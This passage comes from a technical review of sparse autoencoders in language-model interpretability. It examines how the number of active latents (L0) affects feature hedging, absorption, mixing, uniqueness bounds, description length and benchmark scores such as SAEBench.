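where zᵢ is latent i's value and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The sign of the mixing now follows the correlation, as in the experiments. For independent features the covariance is zero, because the bias already supplies the average amount of the missing feature.

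Experiments in Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, support this reading. They trained an SAE with a single latent on data with two features, so that one feature had no latent at all. The latent mainly learned feature 1. What else it learned depended on how often feature 2 occurred with and without feature 1:

| Relation between the features | Feature 2 present, given feature 1 | Feature 2 present, without feature 1 | Feature 2 in the latent |
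| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 20% | 20% | None |
| Feature 2 only occurs with feature 1 | 20% | 0% | Positive |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Positive, if the L1 penalty is low |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | Negative |

In the independent case, the decoder bias learned feature 2 with a strength of 0.2, exactly its average. In the other cases, no single bias value is right both when the latent is on and when it is off, so the latent's direction makes up the difference. Repeating the five-feature experiment without a bias would test this explanation more directly. If the explanation is correct, independent features should then mix positively.

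The bias probably gives less protection in a plain TopK SAE. The theorem applies if some inputs have more than k features, even if the average is no higher than k. If the five features were independent, 32% of inputs would contain more than two of them, although the true L0 is 2. TopK has to drop some of the features on these inputs, so a dropped feature tends to coincide with other active features even if the features are independent overall. BatchTopK avoids this by giving more latents to inputs with more features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK separately because they expected the BatchTopK results to carry over, but plain TopK may mix features even when k equals the true L0.

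### Starting too low and starting too high

An SAE does not necessarily recover if its L0 is corrected later in training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two BatchTopK SAEs on the 50-feature model, one starting at an L0 of 20 and the other at 2. Both L0s moved steadily to the true value of 11 over the first 25,000 training steps and stayed there for another 5,000.

The SAE whose L0 started too high ended with the correct features, while the one whose L0 started too low still had many wrong ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a low L0 pushes the directions into a local minimum, an arrangement that small changes cannot improve even though a better one exists. A high L0 does not push the directions towards particular wrong ones, so the SAE can leave those more easily when the limit on active latents is lowered.

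The second SAE had only 5,000 steps at the correct L0, and longer training might have repaired more of it. But the first SAE needed no more time than that at the correct L0. The result supports training schedules that start with many active latents and reduce the number. Penalty-based training often does this already by starting with a weak penalty and gradually strengthening it.

### Feature hedging

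Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard mixing at low L0 as a form of feature hedging, a term Chanin and colleagues introduced for what happens when an SAE has too few latents in total. When one latent has to serve for two correlated features, representing some of each gives a lower reconstruction error than representing one perfectly and the other not at all. This applies whether the SAE is too narrow or has too few active latents.

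The eigenvector calculation from the two-feature proof also applies here. If feature 2 is active in 20% of the cases where feature 1 is active, and never without feature 1, the best single direction is g₁ + 0.24g₂. In the trained SAE, the latent's cosine similarity with feature 2 was about a quarter of its similarity with feature 1.

A stronger L1 penalty prevents hedging only in some cases. If the features are positively correlated but feature 2 can occur alone, a latent that contains some of feature 2 also fires when feature 2 occurs alone, which increases the penalty. Raising the L1 coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the mixing in that case. It did not help when feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, or when the features were anti-correlated, because mixing then causes no extra activations. Adding a second latent removed the mixing in both the positively correlated and the anti-correlated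 case, even with the weak penalty.

The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the model with 50 features. The 25 most frequent features have a true L0 of 7.6, and the SAEs with L0s near that value had the cleanest latents, though hedging still made them imperfect. A narrow SAE should therefore have a lower L0 than a wide one trained on the same activations.

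#### Hedging in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for signs of hedging in language model SAEs by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. For comparison, they trained the original SAE on the same extra text. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should move along the new latent's direction. They measured how much of the movement lay along the new directions and subtracted the amount expected for random directions.

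In one case, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents on Gemma 2 2B fired on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use.

On the same model, they tested widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below, but it persisted even at the largest width. They also varied L0 from about 5 to 200. BatchTopK SAEs with a very low L0 showed more hedging, but the effect was minor compared with width's.

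This last result is weak evidence that low L0 does little harm in real models, because the measure detects only mixing that goes away when the SAE gets more latents. A BatchTopK SAE with 64 extra latents still has the same number active per token on average, so mixing caused by too low an L0 would mostly remain, and the measure would not detect it.

### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also distort latents when the SAE has a latent for every feature and reconstructs its input perfectly. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent in a Gemma Scope SAE with an L0 of 59 that fires on most tokens starting with "S" but not on "short". A latent specific to the word "short" fires there instead and also supplies the "starts with S" information.

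They checked this by comparing both latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the first letter from the model's activations. The "short" latent was only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe's direction as the main latent, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Removing the "short" latent hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other latent. If they first deleted the part of the latent along the probe's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

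Absorption occurs when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Call the general feature the parent, with direction g₁, and the specific one the child, with direction g₂. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty using a family of SAEs with a parameter δ between 0 and 1:

| | Encoder template | Decoder direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent latent | g₁ − δg₂ | g₁ |
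| Child latent | g₂ | g₂ + δg₁ |

For an input containing both features at strength 1, the parent latent has the value 1 − δ and the child latent has the value 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)g₁ + (g₂ + δg₁) = g₁ + g₂

which is exact for every δ. The sum of the latent values, which the L1 penalty charges for, is 2 − δ, so it is lowest at δ = 1, when the parent latent is completely off. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1. If every direction must have length 1, the child latent's value has to rise to compensate, but the sum still falls, from 2 to about 1.41.

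Absorption also lowers L0. In one toy model, a parent feature is present on 25% of inputs and a child feature on 5%, always together with the parent. If each latent tracked its own feature, the two would contribute 0.30 to L0. With full absorption, the parent latent does not fire when the child is present, so it fires on only 20% of inputs and the two latents contribute 0.25. Perfect reconstruction therefore does not show that L0 is high enough, because when one feature implies another, a single active latent can represent both.

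In hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found higher rates of absorption at lower L0 and at greater width. They counted a case only when the main latents were completely silent and a single other latent clearly took over, so the true rates are probably higher. Hedging and absorption respond differently to width:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What rewards it | Lower reconstruction error | Fewer or weaker activations |
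| Relation between features | Any correlation | One feature implies the other |
| Does each feature have a latent? | No, when width is the cause | Yes |
| What changes | Encoder and decoder mix features in the same way | The parent stops firing on some inputs, and the child's decoder direction includes the parent |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Less hedging | More absorption |
| Effect of a lower L0 | More mixing | More absorption |

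Changing the width reduces one problem at the expense of the other, whereas an L0 that is too low makes both worse.

### Possible effects on steering

Researchers can steer a language model by adding a latent's decoder direction to its activations, for example to make it talk about a particular topic. If the direction mixes several features, this adds the unintended ones too. Suppose a latent's direction has a component of 1 along its intended feature and 0.1 along each of 100 others. Adding ten times this direction adds the intended feature at a strength of 10, but also adds the 100 unrelated features at a strength of 1 each, which together account for half of the added vector's squared length.

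Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that such combinations may never occur in normal text. A token cannot refer to a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once, but a mixed latent could push the model towards all four. Negative components may be worse, because the opposite of a feature's direction may not represent any concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixed latents help explain why steering with SAE latents has often given disappointing results.

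They did not run steering experiments, so the connection with L0 is still a hypothesis. Hedging in narrow SAEs would also produce mixed directions and could cause the same failures even at a suitable L0. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to steer towards the same concepts with SAEs of equal width and different L0s.

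## What goes wrong when too many latents are active

An SAE with too few active latents has to mix features to reconstruct its input well. When too many are active, the SAE can reconstruct the same input in several ways, and minimizing reconstruction error does little to favor the one that matches the language model's features. The mathematical argument for this problem is exact, but it applies to SAEs less directly than it first appears. In experiments, a high L0 does significant damage but leaves many latents intact.

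### When several codes fit one vector

The encoder example used three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.8, 0.6). The vector (1, 1) equals both d₁ + d₂ and 0.25d₂ + 1.25d₃. Both codes reconstruct it exactly using two active latents with positive values, so the vector alone doesn't determine whether latent 1 or latent 3 should be active. The vector (2, 0) is less ambiguous, because 2d₁ is its only exact code with a single active latent.

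The same thing happens on a much larger scale in a language model. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on it. Almost any 2,304 of the latents' decoder directions can rebuild any activation vector exactly if negative values are allowed. Latents cannot go negative, which rules out most sets. If the directions were random, a given set would have a 1 in 2^2,304 chance of needing only positive values. But there are about 2^12,000 sets to choose from, so roughly 2^9,700 of them would still give a perfect reconstruction. Perfect reconstruction at an L0 of 2,304 is therefore no evidence that the right latents are active.

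#### The spark condition

A classical result gives an L0 below which this cannot happen. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) states it in terms of a dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them with no zero weights equals zero. In the plane, d₁, d₂ and d₃ are dependent but no two of them are, so the spark is 3.

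The theorem covers any code with fewer than spark/2 active latents. Every other code for the same vector then has more active latents, so the first code is the only sparsest one. The proof takes three steps:

1. If two codes rebuild the same vector, subtracting one from the other gives a set of weights that rebuilds the zero vector.
2. By the definition of the spark, those weights include at least as many nonzero entries as the spark.
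3. The difference cannot have more nonzero entries than the two codes have together. If one code has fewer than half the spark, the other must have more than half.

In the plane example, the guarantee covers only one active latent, because the number of active latents must be less than half the spark, which is 1.5. In n dimensions, any n + 1 directions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most n + 1. Random directions reach this maximum. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the spark is at most 2,305, and no dictionary of any width can guarantee unique codes above 1,152 active latents.

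#### The coherence bound

Finding the spark of a real dictionary means searching through subsets of its directions, which is hopeless with 32,768 of them. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, are the source of a condition that is much easier to check. It uses the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. A code with k active latents is the only sparsest one if

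k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

To derive the bound, suppose s directions of length 1 have a weighted sum of zero, and let c be the size of the largest weight. Each of the other s − 1 directions can cancel at most μc along the direction with the largest weight. Cancelling all of c therefore requires (s − 1)μ ≥ 1, or s ≥ 1 + 1/μ. The spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, and the bound is half of that.

With more directions than dimensions, μ cannot be zero. The Welch bound sets a minimum for m directions in n dimensions:

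μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1)))

For 32,768 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the minimum μ is 0.020, so 1/μ is at most 49.8 and k must be below 25.4. Even a perfectly spread dictionary of this size therefore guarantees unique codes only up to 25 active latents. Width makes little difference, since the limit falls only to 24 with an unlimited number of latents. The limit is roughly half the square root of the dimension.

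Real dictionaries do far worse on this test, because a single close pair out of 537 million determines μ. Many dense latents come in nearly opposite pairs. If one pair has a cosine similarity of −0.95, μ is at least 0.95 and the guarantee covers just one active latent. This limit is somewhat too strict for SAEs, because the theorem allows negative activations and so treats two opposite directions as interchangeable, but a ReLU latent's activation can't be negative.

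#### Guarantees, not points of failure

The Donoho-Elad theorem guarantees that a sparse representation is unique when sparsity is below a threshold, but the representation may still be unique above it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reverse this condition when they write that the representation is unique only below the threshold.

A code with more active latents than the guarantee covers is usually still unique. In three dimensions, directions in general position have a spark of 4, so the guarantee covers only one active latent. A vector built from two of them lies in the plane they span. The planes of all other pairs cross this plane only along lines, so almost every vector in it has just one code with two active latents. By the same reasoning, exact codes in n dimensions usually stay unique until k reaches n. When reconstruction is only approximate, several quite different codes can come close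 to the same vector well before that point.

The coherence bound is conservative. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, μ is at least 0.107, so the bound covers at most 5 active features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested synthetic data with these dimensions and 10 active features, and a classical method that learned its own dictionary still scored 0.98 out of 1 for recovering the true codes.

These theorems also assume the dictionary is given, but an SAE has to learn it, and different conditions apply to recovering the directions themselves. Garfinkle and Hillar (2019), in *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation*, prove that some or all of the original directions can be recovered from noisy data even if the dictionary fails the spark condition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also cite a 2018 result by Wu and Yu on when the true dictionary is locally identifiable,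 meaning that no nearby dictionary does as well. The result allows a number of active features up to the order of 1/μ², which for the best-spread Gemma dictionary is about 2,500 times an unspecified constant. The same overlap between directions therefore gives one limit of 25 and another that could be in the hundreds or thousands, so neither can serve as a ceiling on L0 by itself.

### Spare latents in a toy model

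Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE with an L0 of 18, trained on the toy model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, mixed features in some latents and learned many others correctly. The features in that model are all perpendicular, so with the correct dictionary every code is unique at any L0 and the coherence bound sets no limit. An L0 can therefore satisfy every uniqueness condition and still be too high for training to find the right directions.

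A two-feature example shows how spare latents allow this. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a rival dictionary has directions that lean away from each other, (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1). Both rebuild every input exactly, with these values:

| Input | True directions | Leaning directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 alone, (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1.04 and 0.21 |
| Feature 2 alone, (0, 1) | 0 and 1 | 0.21 and 1.04 |
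| Both features, (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1.25 and 1.25 |

If two features each occur alone on 40% of inputs and together on the other 20%, the true L0 is 1.2. A dictionary with one latent per feature reconstructs these inputs perfectly at that L0. If each latent also contains a negative amount of the other feature, perfect reconstruction always requires both latents to be active. An SAE limited to an L0 of 1.2 cannot use this second dictionary without adding error, but an SAE with an L0 of 2 can reconstruct the inputs perfectly with either one, even though the second mixes the features.

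When L0 is too high, the correct dictionary still has the lowest possible error, unlike when L0 is too low, but other dictionaries have the same error. Gradient descent therefore doesn't push latents away from correct directions once they have reached them. This fits the results that many latents stayed correct at an L0 of 18 and that the SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 recovered fully.

The mixing still gets worse as L0 moves further from the correct value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that the SAEs deteriorated as L0 moved further from 11 in either direction. An L0 of 18 is only 64% too high, but Bal's toy SAEs, which had roughly 4 to 13 times as many active latents as there were features, also recovered fewer features as L0 rose.

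### Description length

Another argument against a high L0, from information theory, is that a long code is a poor explanation. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats an SAE as a way to send activation vectors to someone else. The sender transmits the code for each token, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the vector. The paper then applies the minimum description length (MDL) principle, under which the best explanation is the one that takes the fewest bits, provided that it is accurate enough.

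For each active latent, the sender has to transmit its value and say which latent it is. With B bits of precision for each value and m latents in the dictionary, the cost per token is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ m)

Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate the code length for a public SAE on GPT-2 with about 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. Each active latent takes 7 bits for its value and 14.6 bits to identify which latent it is, so the code takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the activation vector's 768 numbers directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

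The opposite extreme is a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that exactly one latent is active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, but they appear to have multiplied the 1,999 bits that identify the latent by the 7 bits for its value. Their own formula adds the two, which gives about 2,006 bits. That is still more than the 1,405 bits for the moderately sparse code, which remains the shortest of the three, but by a much smaller margin.

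#### The same sums for Gemma 2 2B

The formula overstates the cost when many latents are active, because it pays for naming them in a particular order. The order carries no information, since the decoder just adds everything up. If every set of k latents is equally likely, naming the set takes log₂ C(m, k) bits, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of m. Here are both versions for 32,768 latents with 8-bit values:

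| L0 | Bits by the formula of Ayonrinde and colleagues | Bits when order is ignored | Share of the raw vector, order ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1,150 | 940 | 5% |
| 200 | 4,600 | 3,350 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 46,000 | 26,900 | 146% |

The raw vector takes 2,304 × 8 = 18,432 bits. The SAE's code for an activation becomes longer than this at an L0 of about 800 by the first formula, or about 1,300 if we ignore the order of the active latents.

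The break-even point depends on several assumptions:

- Precision matters a good deal. With 5 bits per value, for both the latents and the raw vector, the break-even L0 falls from 1,300 to about 1,000, and with 16 bits it rises to about 1,700.
- Real latents fire at very different rates, and a sender who knows the rates can use shorter names for common latents. That shortens the SAE's code and raises the break-even point.
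- The entries of a raw activation vector are correlated, so a good compression scheme would need fewer than 8 bits for each. That lowers the break-even point.
- The comparison ignores accuracy. The raw vector is exact apart from rounding, while the SAE leaves some error, and more of it at an L0 of 50 than at 2,000.
- The receiver also needs the decoder. Its 75 million numbers take about 600 million bits, but this adds only about 1.2 bits per token over 500 million tokens.

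A short code is also not necessarily interpretable, and an SAE just above the break-even point could still have clear latents. Still, the calculation makes an L0 of 2,000 hard to defend as a simplification of this layer. An L0 of 200 is well below the break-even point under any of these assumptions.

#### Description length and L0 can disagree

Minimising L0 and minimising description length often favour the same SAE, but not always. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, independently, and therefore together on 1%. An SAE can represent them with two latents, or it can add a third that fires in place of the other two when A and B occur together. The third latent reduces L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but lengthens the shortest code from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token. If A and B instead occur together on 5% of tokens, the third latent shortens the code to 0.859 bits. L0 falls in both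 cases, so minimising L0 always favours adding the combined latent, while minimising description length favours it only when the combination is common enough.

Hierarchies are another case where the simpler explanation can have a somewhat higher L0. Suppose 10% of tokens mention an animal and 2% mention a bird. Separate latents for "bird" and "animal other than a bird" have an L0 of 0.10. A latent for "animal" and another for "this animal is a bird" have an L0 of 0.12, but a sender can skip the second latent whenever the first is off. The code then takes 0.541 bits per token instead of 0.544. The saving is tiny in this example, but Ayonrinde and colleagues state that the hierarchical code is always shorter.

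#### Using description length to choose an SAE

Ayonrinde and colleagues first fix an acceptable error. They train SAEs of various widths and L0s that all meet it, reduce the precision of the latent values until the error starts to rise, and calculate each SAE's code length from how often each latent takes each value. They then choose the SAE with the shortest code.

One experiment compared BatchTopK SAEs trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The SAEs all had a mean squared error of about 0.015. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits or diffuse patterns that covered much of the image. Wide SAEs with a low L0 learned directions that looked like whole digits from the training set. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest code, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share. Strokes are a more sensible way to decompose a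 digit than fragments or whole digits, but this judgement rests on looking at samples of latents, and handwritten digits are much simpler than language.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method cannot be used to choose L0 for an SAE of a given width. It only works for comparing SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction error, and at a fixed width the error changes with L0. For example, by the scaling formula for GPT-4, an SAE with 131,072 latents and a k of 64 has about the same error as one with 32,768 latents and a k of 180. With 8-bit values, the formula of Ayonrinde and colleagues gives 1,600 bits for the first and 4,140 for the second, so the wider SAE is preferable. But the method can't be used to choose between a k of 100 and a k of 180 for an SAE with 32,768 latents.

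Adding the number of bits needed to transmit the remaining error would make SAEs with different errors comparable. The resulting measure would be similar to the total-information score that Bricken and colleagues abandoned. Training many SAEs to the same error also takes a lot of compute, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge.

### The work of reading a code

Someone who wants to understand an activation has to read the descriptions of its active latents. At ten seconds per description, reading them for one token takes about 8 minutes at an L0 of 50, 33 minutes at 200, and five and a half hours at 2,000.

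These times assume that a reader can understand each latent independently of the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this property independent additivity and consider it essential for interpretability. With it, the explanation of a whole code is the sum of the explanations of its parts, as "big" plus "blue" plus "ball" gives "big blue ball". Without it, a reader who had to check how each pair of active latents interacts would have 1,225 pairs to check at an L0 of 50, 19,900 at 200 and about 2 million at 2,000. Leaning directions like those in the two-feature example create this problem. When feature 1 occurs alone, both latents are on, and a reader has to combine their values to tell that feature 2 is absent.

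When latents are additive, the work of reading them grows only in proportion to L0. A reader can start with the latents that contribute most to the reconstruction and stop when the rest add little. Latents that stay active throughout a passage, including many of the dense ones, need to be read only once. A researcher monitoring a model for a single concept may need to look at only one latent, whatever the L0.

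### Ceilings in the literature

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say most practitioners would expect too high an L0 to break an SAE because its codes become dense. They also mention an adaptive design that keeps adding latents until their combined length is close to that of the input, and say its L0 ends up much higher than people typically consider practical. They give no numbers for either claim.

Bricken and colleagues complained that their total information score could favour runs with an average L0 in the hundreds. They based this criticism on their own impression of the latents and did not test how interpretability changes with L0. They were also studying a layer of only 512 neurons. An L0 of 300 is 59% of the dimension there but 13% in Gemma 2 2B, so the same count may be excessive in one model and moderate in the other.

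Gao and colleagues warn that as the number of active latents, k, approaches the dimension of the activations, reconstruction becomes trivial and their trends in latent quality stop holding because the latents become dense. For example, in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, two of their measures improved as k rose but got worse at k = 512. One was how well the best single latent could recognise a known concept, averaged over 61 classification tasks. The other was how few of the model's output scores changed when they removed a latent.

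The most extreme SAE in their experiments has 2,048 latents and a k of 512, so the average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens. They note that its latents are easy to explain on average, but only because it is trivial to describe a pattern that is present nearly everywhere. A high explanation score at such an L0 is therefore not evidence that the latents represent specific concepts.

A k of 512 is two-thirds of the dimension of GPT-2 small. The same fraction in Gemma 2 2B would be an L0 of 1,536, somewhat above the spark limit of 1,152 and the break-even point of about 1,300. The three values are similar because they all scale roughly with the dimension. They give little guidance about an L0 of 200 or 500, where the choice is harder in practice.

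### Gemma 2 2B at L0s from 10 to 2,000

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing in BatchTopK SAEs trained on one billion tokens from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They projected each activation vector onto each decoder direction and plotted the projections in a histogram. If a latent's direction contains only its own feature, an input without that feature should give a projection close to zero. If the direction also contains 0.1 of a second feature and −0.1 of a third, an input where the second has a strength of 10 gives a projection of 1, and an input where the third has a strength of 10 gives −1. Mixing should therefore widen the histogram's peak around zero.

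They report the following for four L0 values:

| L0 | Shape of the histogram | Their interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Wide peak around zero | Latents mix correlated features |
| 200 | Much narrower peak | L0 is near the right value |
| 750 | Even narrower peak, plus a large hump of projections above 10 | Some latents are cleaner, others mix features |
| 2,000 | Wide peak around zero | Latents mix correlated features |

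The result at 750 is inconsistent with every latent getting worse once L0 passes the correct value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that an L0 of 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others, which can happen because BatchTopK latents share one threshold. Suppose interference on latent A reaches 0.5, while latent B's feature sometimes has a strength of only 0.3. With a shared threshold of 0.4, latent A sometimes fires when its feature is absent, and latent B sometimes fails to fire when its feature is present. Moving the threshold to help one latent hurts the other.

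The histogram is only indirect evidence for this account, since nobody knows the true features of Gemma 2 2B. Part of the hump may come from ordinary active latents, because an active latent usually has a large positive projection. If these SAEs have 32,768 latents, like the others in the study, about 0.6% of token-latent pairs are active at an L0 of 200 and 2.3% at 750. The hump should grow with that share even if no latent mixes features. A separate histogram for each latent would show whether the strong projections come from a small group of latents that fire too often or from the whole dictionary.

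The peak around zero has other possible causes. If many decoder directions align with a direction in which the activations vary widely, their projections will spread out for that reason alone. Comparing L0s of 200 and 2,000 is still informative, because the SAEs are applied to the same activations and differ in their directions. The typical direction responds more strongly to arbitrary inputs at an L0 of 2,000 than at 200, whereas a specific latent should respond weakly to them.

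#### JumpReLU and BatchTopK

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained JumpReLU SAEs on the same layer and compared them with the BatchTopK SAEs across a wide range of L0 values. One measure was decoder pairwise cosine similarity, the average absolute cosine between decoder directions, which should rise as latents come to share features. The two designs behaved similarly at low L0, but at high L0 this measure increased much less in the JumpReLU SAEs than in the BatchTopK ones.

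The JumpReLU SAEs also did better at sparse probing when L0 was high. In this test, a classifier has to recognise a labelled concept from a small number of latents, here 16. The advantage is clear in a plot but would be less noticeable in use, because the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by less than 0.1. Still, both measures show that the harm at a given L0 depends on how the SAE was trained.

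JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso credit for part of the difference. In the example with latents A and B, training could avoid both errors by setting a threshold of 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B.

The penalty may also contribute to the JumpReLU SAEs' advantage. BatchTopK training does not penalize an SAE for using all the active latents it is allowed, so in the two-feature example it does not favor the true directions over the leaning ones. The JumpReLU SAEs had a tanh penalty, following Anthropic's recipe. With the steepness of 4 used earlier, the penalty on an input that contains only feature 1 is about 1.0λ with the true directions and 1.7λ with the leaning ones. A high L0 requires a small λ, which weakens this effect but does not remove it. Training JumpReLU SAEs with the same penalty but one threshold for all latents would show how much of the advantage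 comes from the penalty and how much from separate thresholds.

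## What interpretability tests find at different L0 values

Interpretability tests measure properties such as whether a short description of a latent predicts when it will fire. On the most widely used test, scores tend to fall as L0 rises, though some of the decline may come from how the scores are calculated. On several other tests, scores are better at a higher L0.

### How an automated interpretability score is produced

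Reading thousands of latents by hand takes too long, so researchers have a language model do it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, adapted a method by Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, used the suite and describe the procedure in more detail. For each latent, it goes as follows:

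1. Run the language model and the SAE on a sample of text and record where the latent fires.
2. Cut out windows of 21 tokens. Twelve surround the latent's strongest activations, seven come from its weaker activations (the stronger of these being more likely to be picked), and ten come from random places.
3. Show 15 of the activating windows to a judge, the language model GPT-4o mini, with the activating tokens highlighted. The judge writes a short description of when the latent fires.
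4. Shuffle the other four activating windows with the ten random ones and show all 14 to the judge without highlights. Using the description, the judge lists the windows in which it expects the latent to fire.
5. Count a window as active if the latent exceeds 1% of its highest recorded value anywhere in it. The score is the share of the 14 windows that the judge classified correctly.

If the judge finds three of the four activating windows and wrongly picks one random window, it has classified 12 of the 14 correctly, so the latent scores 0.86. SAEBench averages the scores of 1,000 latents to score the SAE.

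These scores need to be compared with guessing. If the latent fires in none of the random windows, a judge that always answers "none" scores 10/14, or 0.71. But latents fire more often at a higher L0, so more of the random windows contain an activation. For an SAE with 16,384 latents that all fire equally often and independently from token to token, the best score from giving the same answer for every window is:

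| L0 | Average firing frequency | Random windows with an activation | Best score without reading the windows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.3% | 6% | 0.67 |
| 160 | 1.0% | 19% | 0.58 |
| 320 | 2.0% | 34% | 0.53 |
| 820 | 5.0% | 66% | 0.76 |

At an L0 of 820, the best single answer is "all of them". A perfect description would score 1 at any L0, but a vague one scores lower at an L0 of 320 than at 50 only because guessing becomes less effective. Real latents fire at very uneven rates, most of them below the average, so the effect on a typical latent is smaller than in the table.

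#### What the score leaves out

The test scores each latent separately. If 200 latents are active on a token, each could have a good description, but the test doesn't measure whether someone who read all 200 descriptions would understand the activation vector. So the effort of reading a long code doesn't affect the score.

The average score also gives every latent the same weight, although frequently active latents make up most of those active on a typical token. In the TopK SAE that Chaudhry and colleagues measured, the most frequently active 10% of latents accounted for 86% of the activity. If those latents scored 0.60 and the rest scored 0.85, the SAE's average score would be 0.825, but the average for the latents active on a token would be only about 0.635.

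Finally, the test uses only the places where a latent fires and ignores its decoder direction, so the hypothetical French poetry latent with a negative amount of "Harry Potter" in its direction could get a perfect score. This may help explain why the score favours low L0 values even though toy models show more mixing there. When few latents can be active, each tends to fire only on its strongest matches, which are easy to describe even if the direction is wrong.

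### SAEBench from L0 20 to 1,000

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. They tested L0 values from 20 to about 1,000, a much wider range than the 20 to 200 usual in the literature. They publish the scores as plots and describe these trends, mainly for the widest SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

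| Test | What it measures | As L0 rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a description predicts when a latent fires | Often gets worse |
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text with the SAE spliced in | Improves |
| Absorption | Whether specific latents take over from general ones | Improves (less absorption) |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity and leave others intact | Improves, with the best scores above 400 |
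| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing latents for one class affects only that class | Improves, with a strong preference for values above 400 |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent can identify a labelled concept | Tends to peak at moderate values |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents can correct a biased classifier | Tends to peak at moderate values |
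| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology | No trend described |

SAEBench concludes that no single L0 is best for every task and recommends 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. That range depends on which tests the benchmark includes and how much weight each one gets. Someone who only wanted to edit facts in the model would choose a much higher L0.

#### Tests that favour a high L0

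RAVEL and TPP both measure whether an SAE keeps independent concepts apart. In RAVEL, the tester copies some of the latent values for "Tokyo" into the SAE's encoding of "Paris" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city. The score averages how well the intended change succeeds and how well everything else is preserved. A method that learns its own directions for the task scored 0.87, which Karvonen and colleagues use as a practical upper reference.

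TPP starts with a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. The tester removes the latents most relevant to one class, measures how much each classifier's accuracy falls, and subtracts the average drop for the other classes from the drop for that class. If accuracy falls by 25 percentage points for dentists and by an average of 2 points for the other professions, the score for dentists is 0.23.

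Karvonen and colleagues did not expect these tests to favour L0 values above 400. They suggest that a very sparse SAE has to pack several concepts into each active latent, which makes the concepts harder to separate. This is consistent with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that latents mix concepts when L0 is too low.

Better reconstruction could also explain part of the trend, even if the latents are no easier for people to understand. In RAVEL, the model continues from the SAE's reconstruction alone, so an SAE with a low L0 loses points for any fact that it reconstructs badly. In TPP, the tester adds the reconstruction error back after removing latents. Any information about a class that the SAE failed to capture stays in that error, where removing latents cannot affect it, and a higher L0 leaves less information there.

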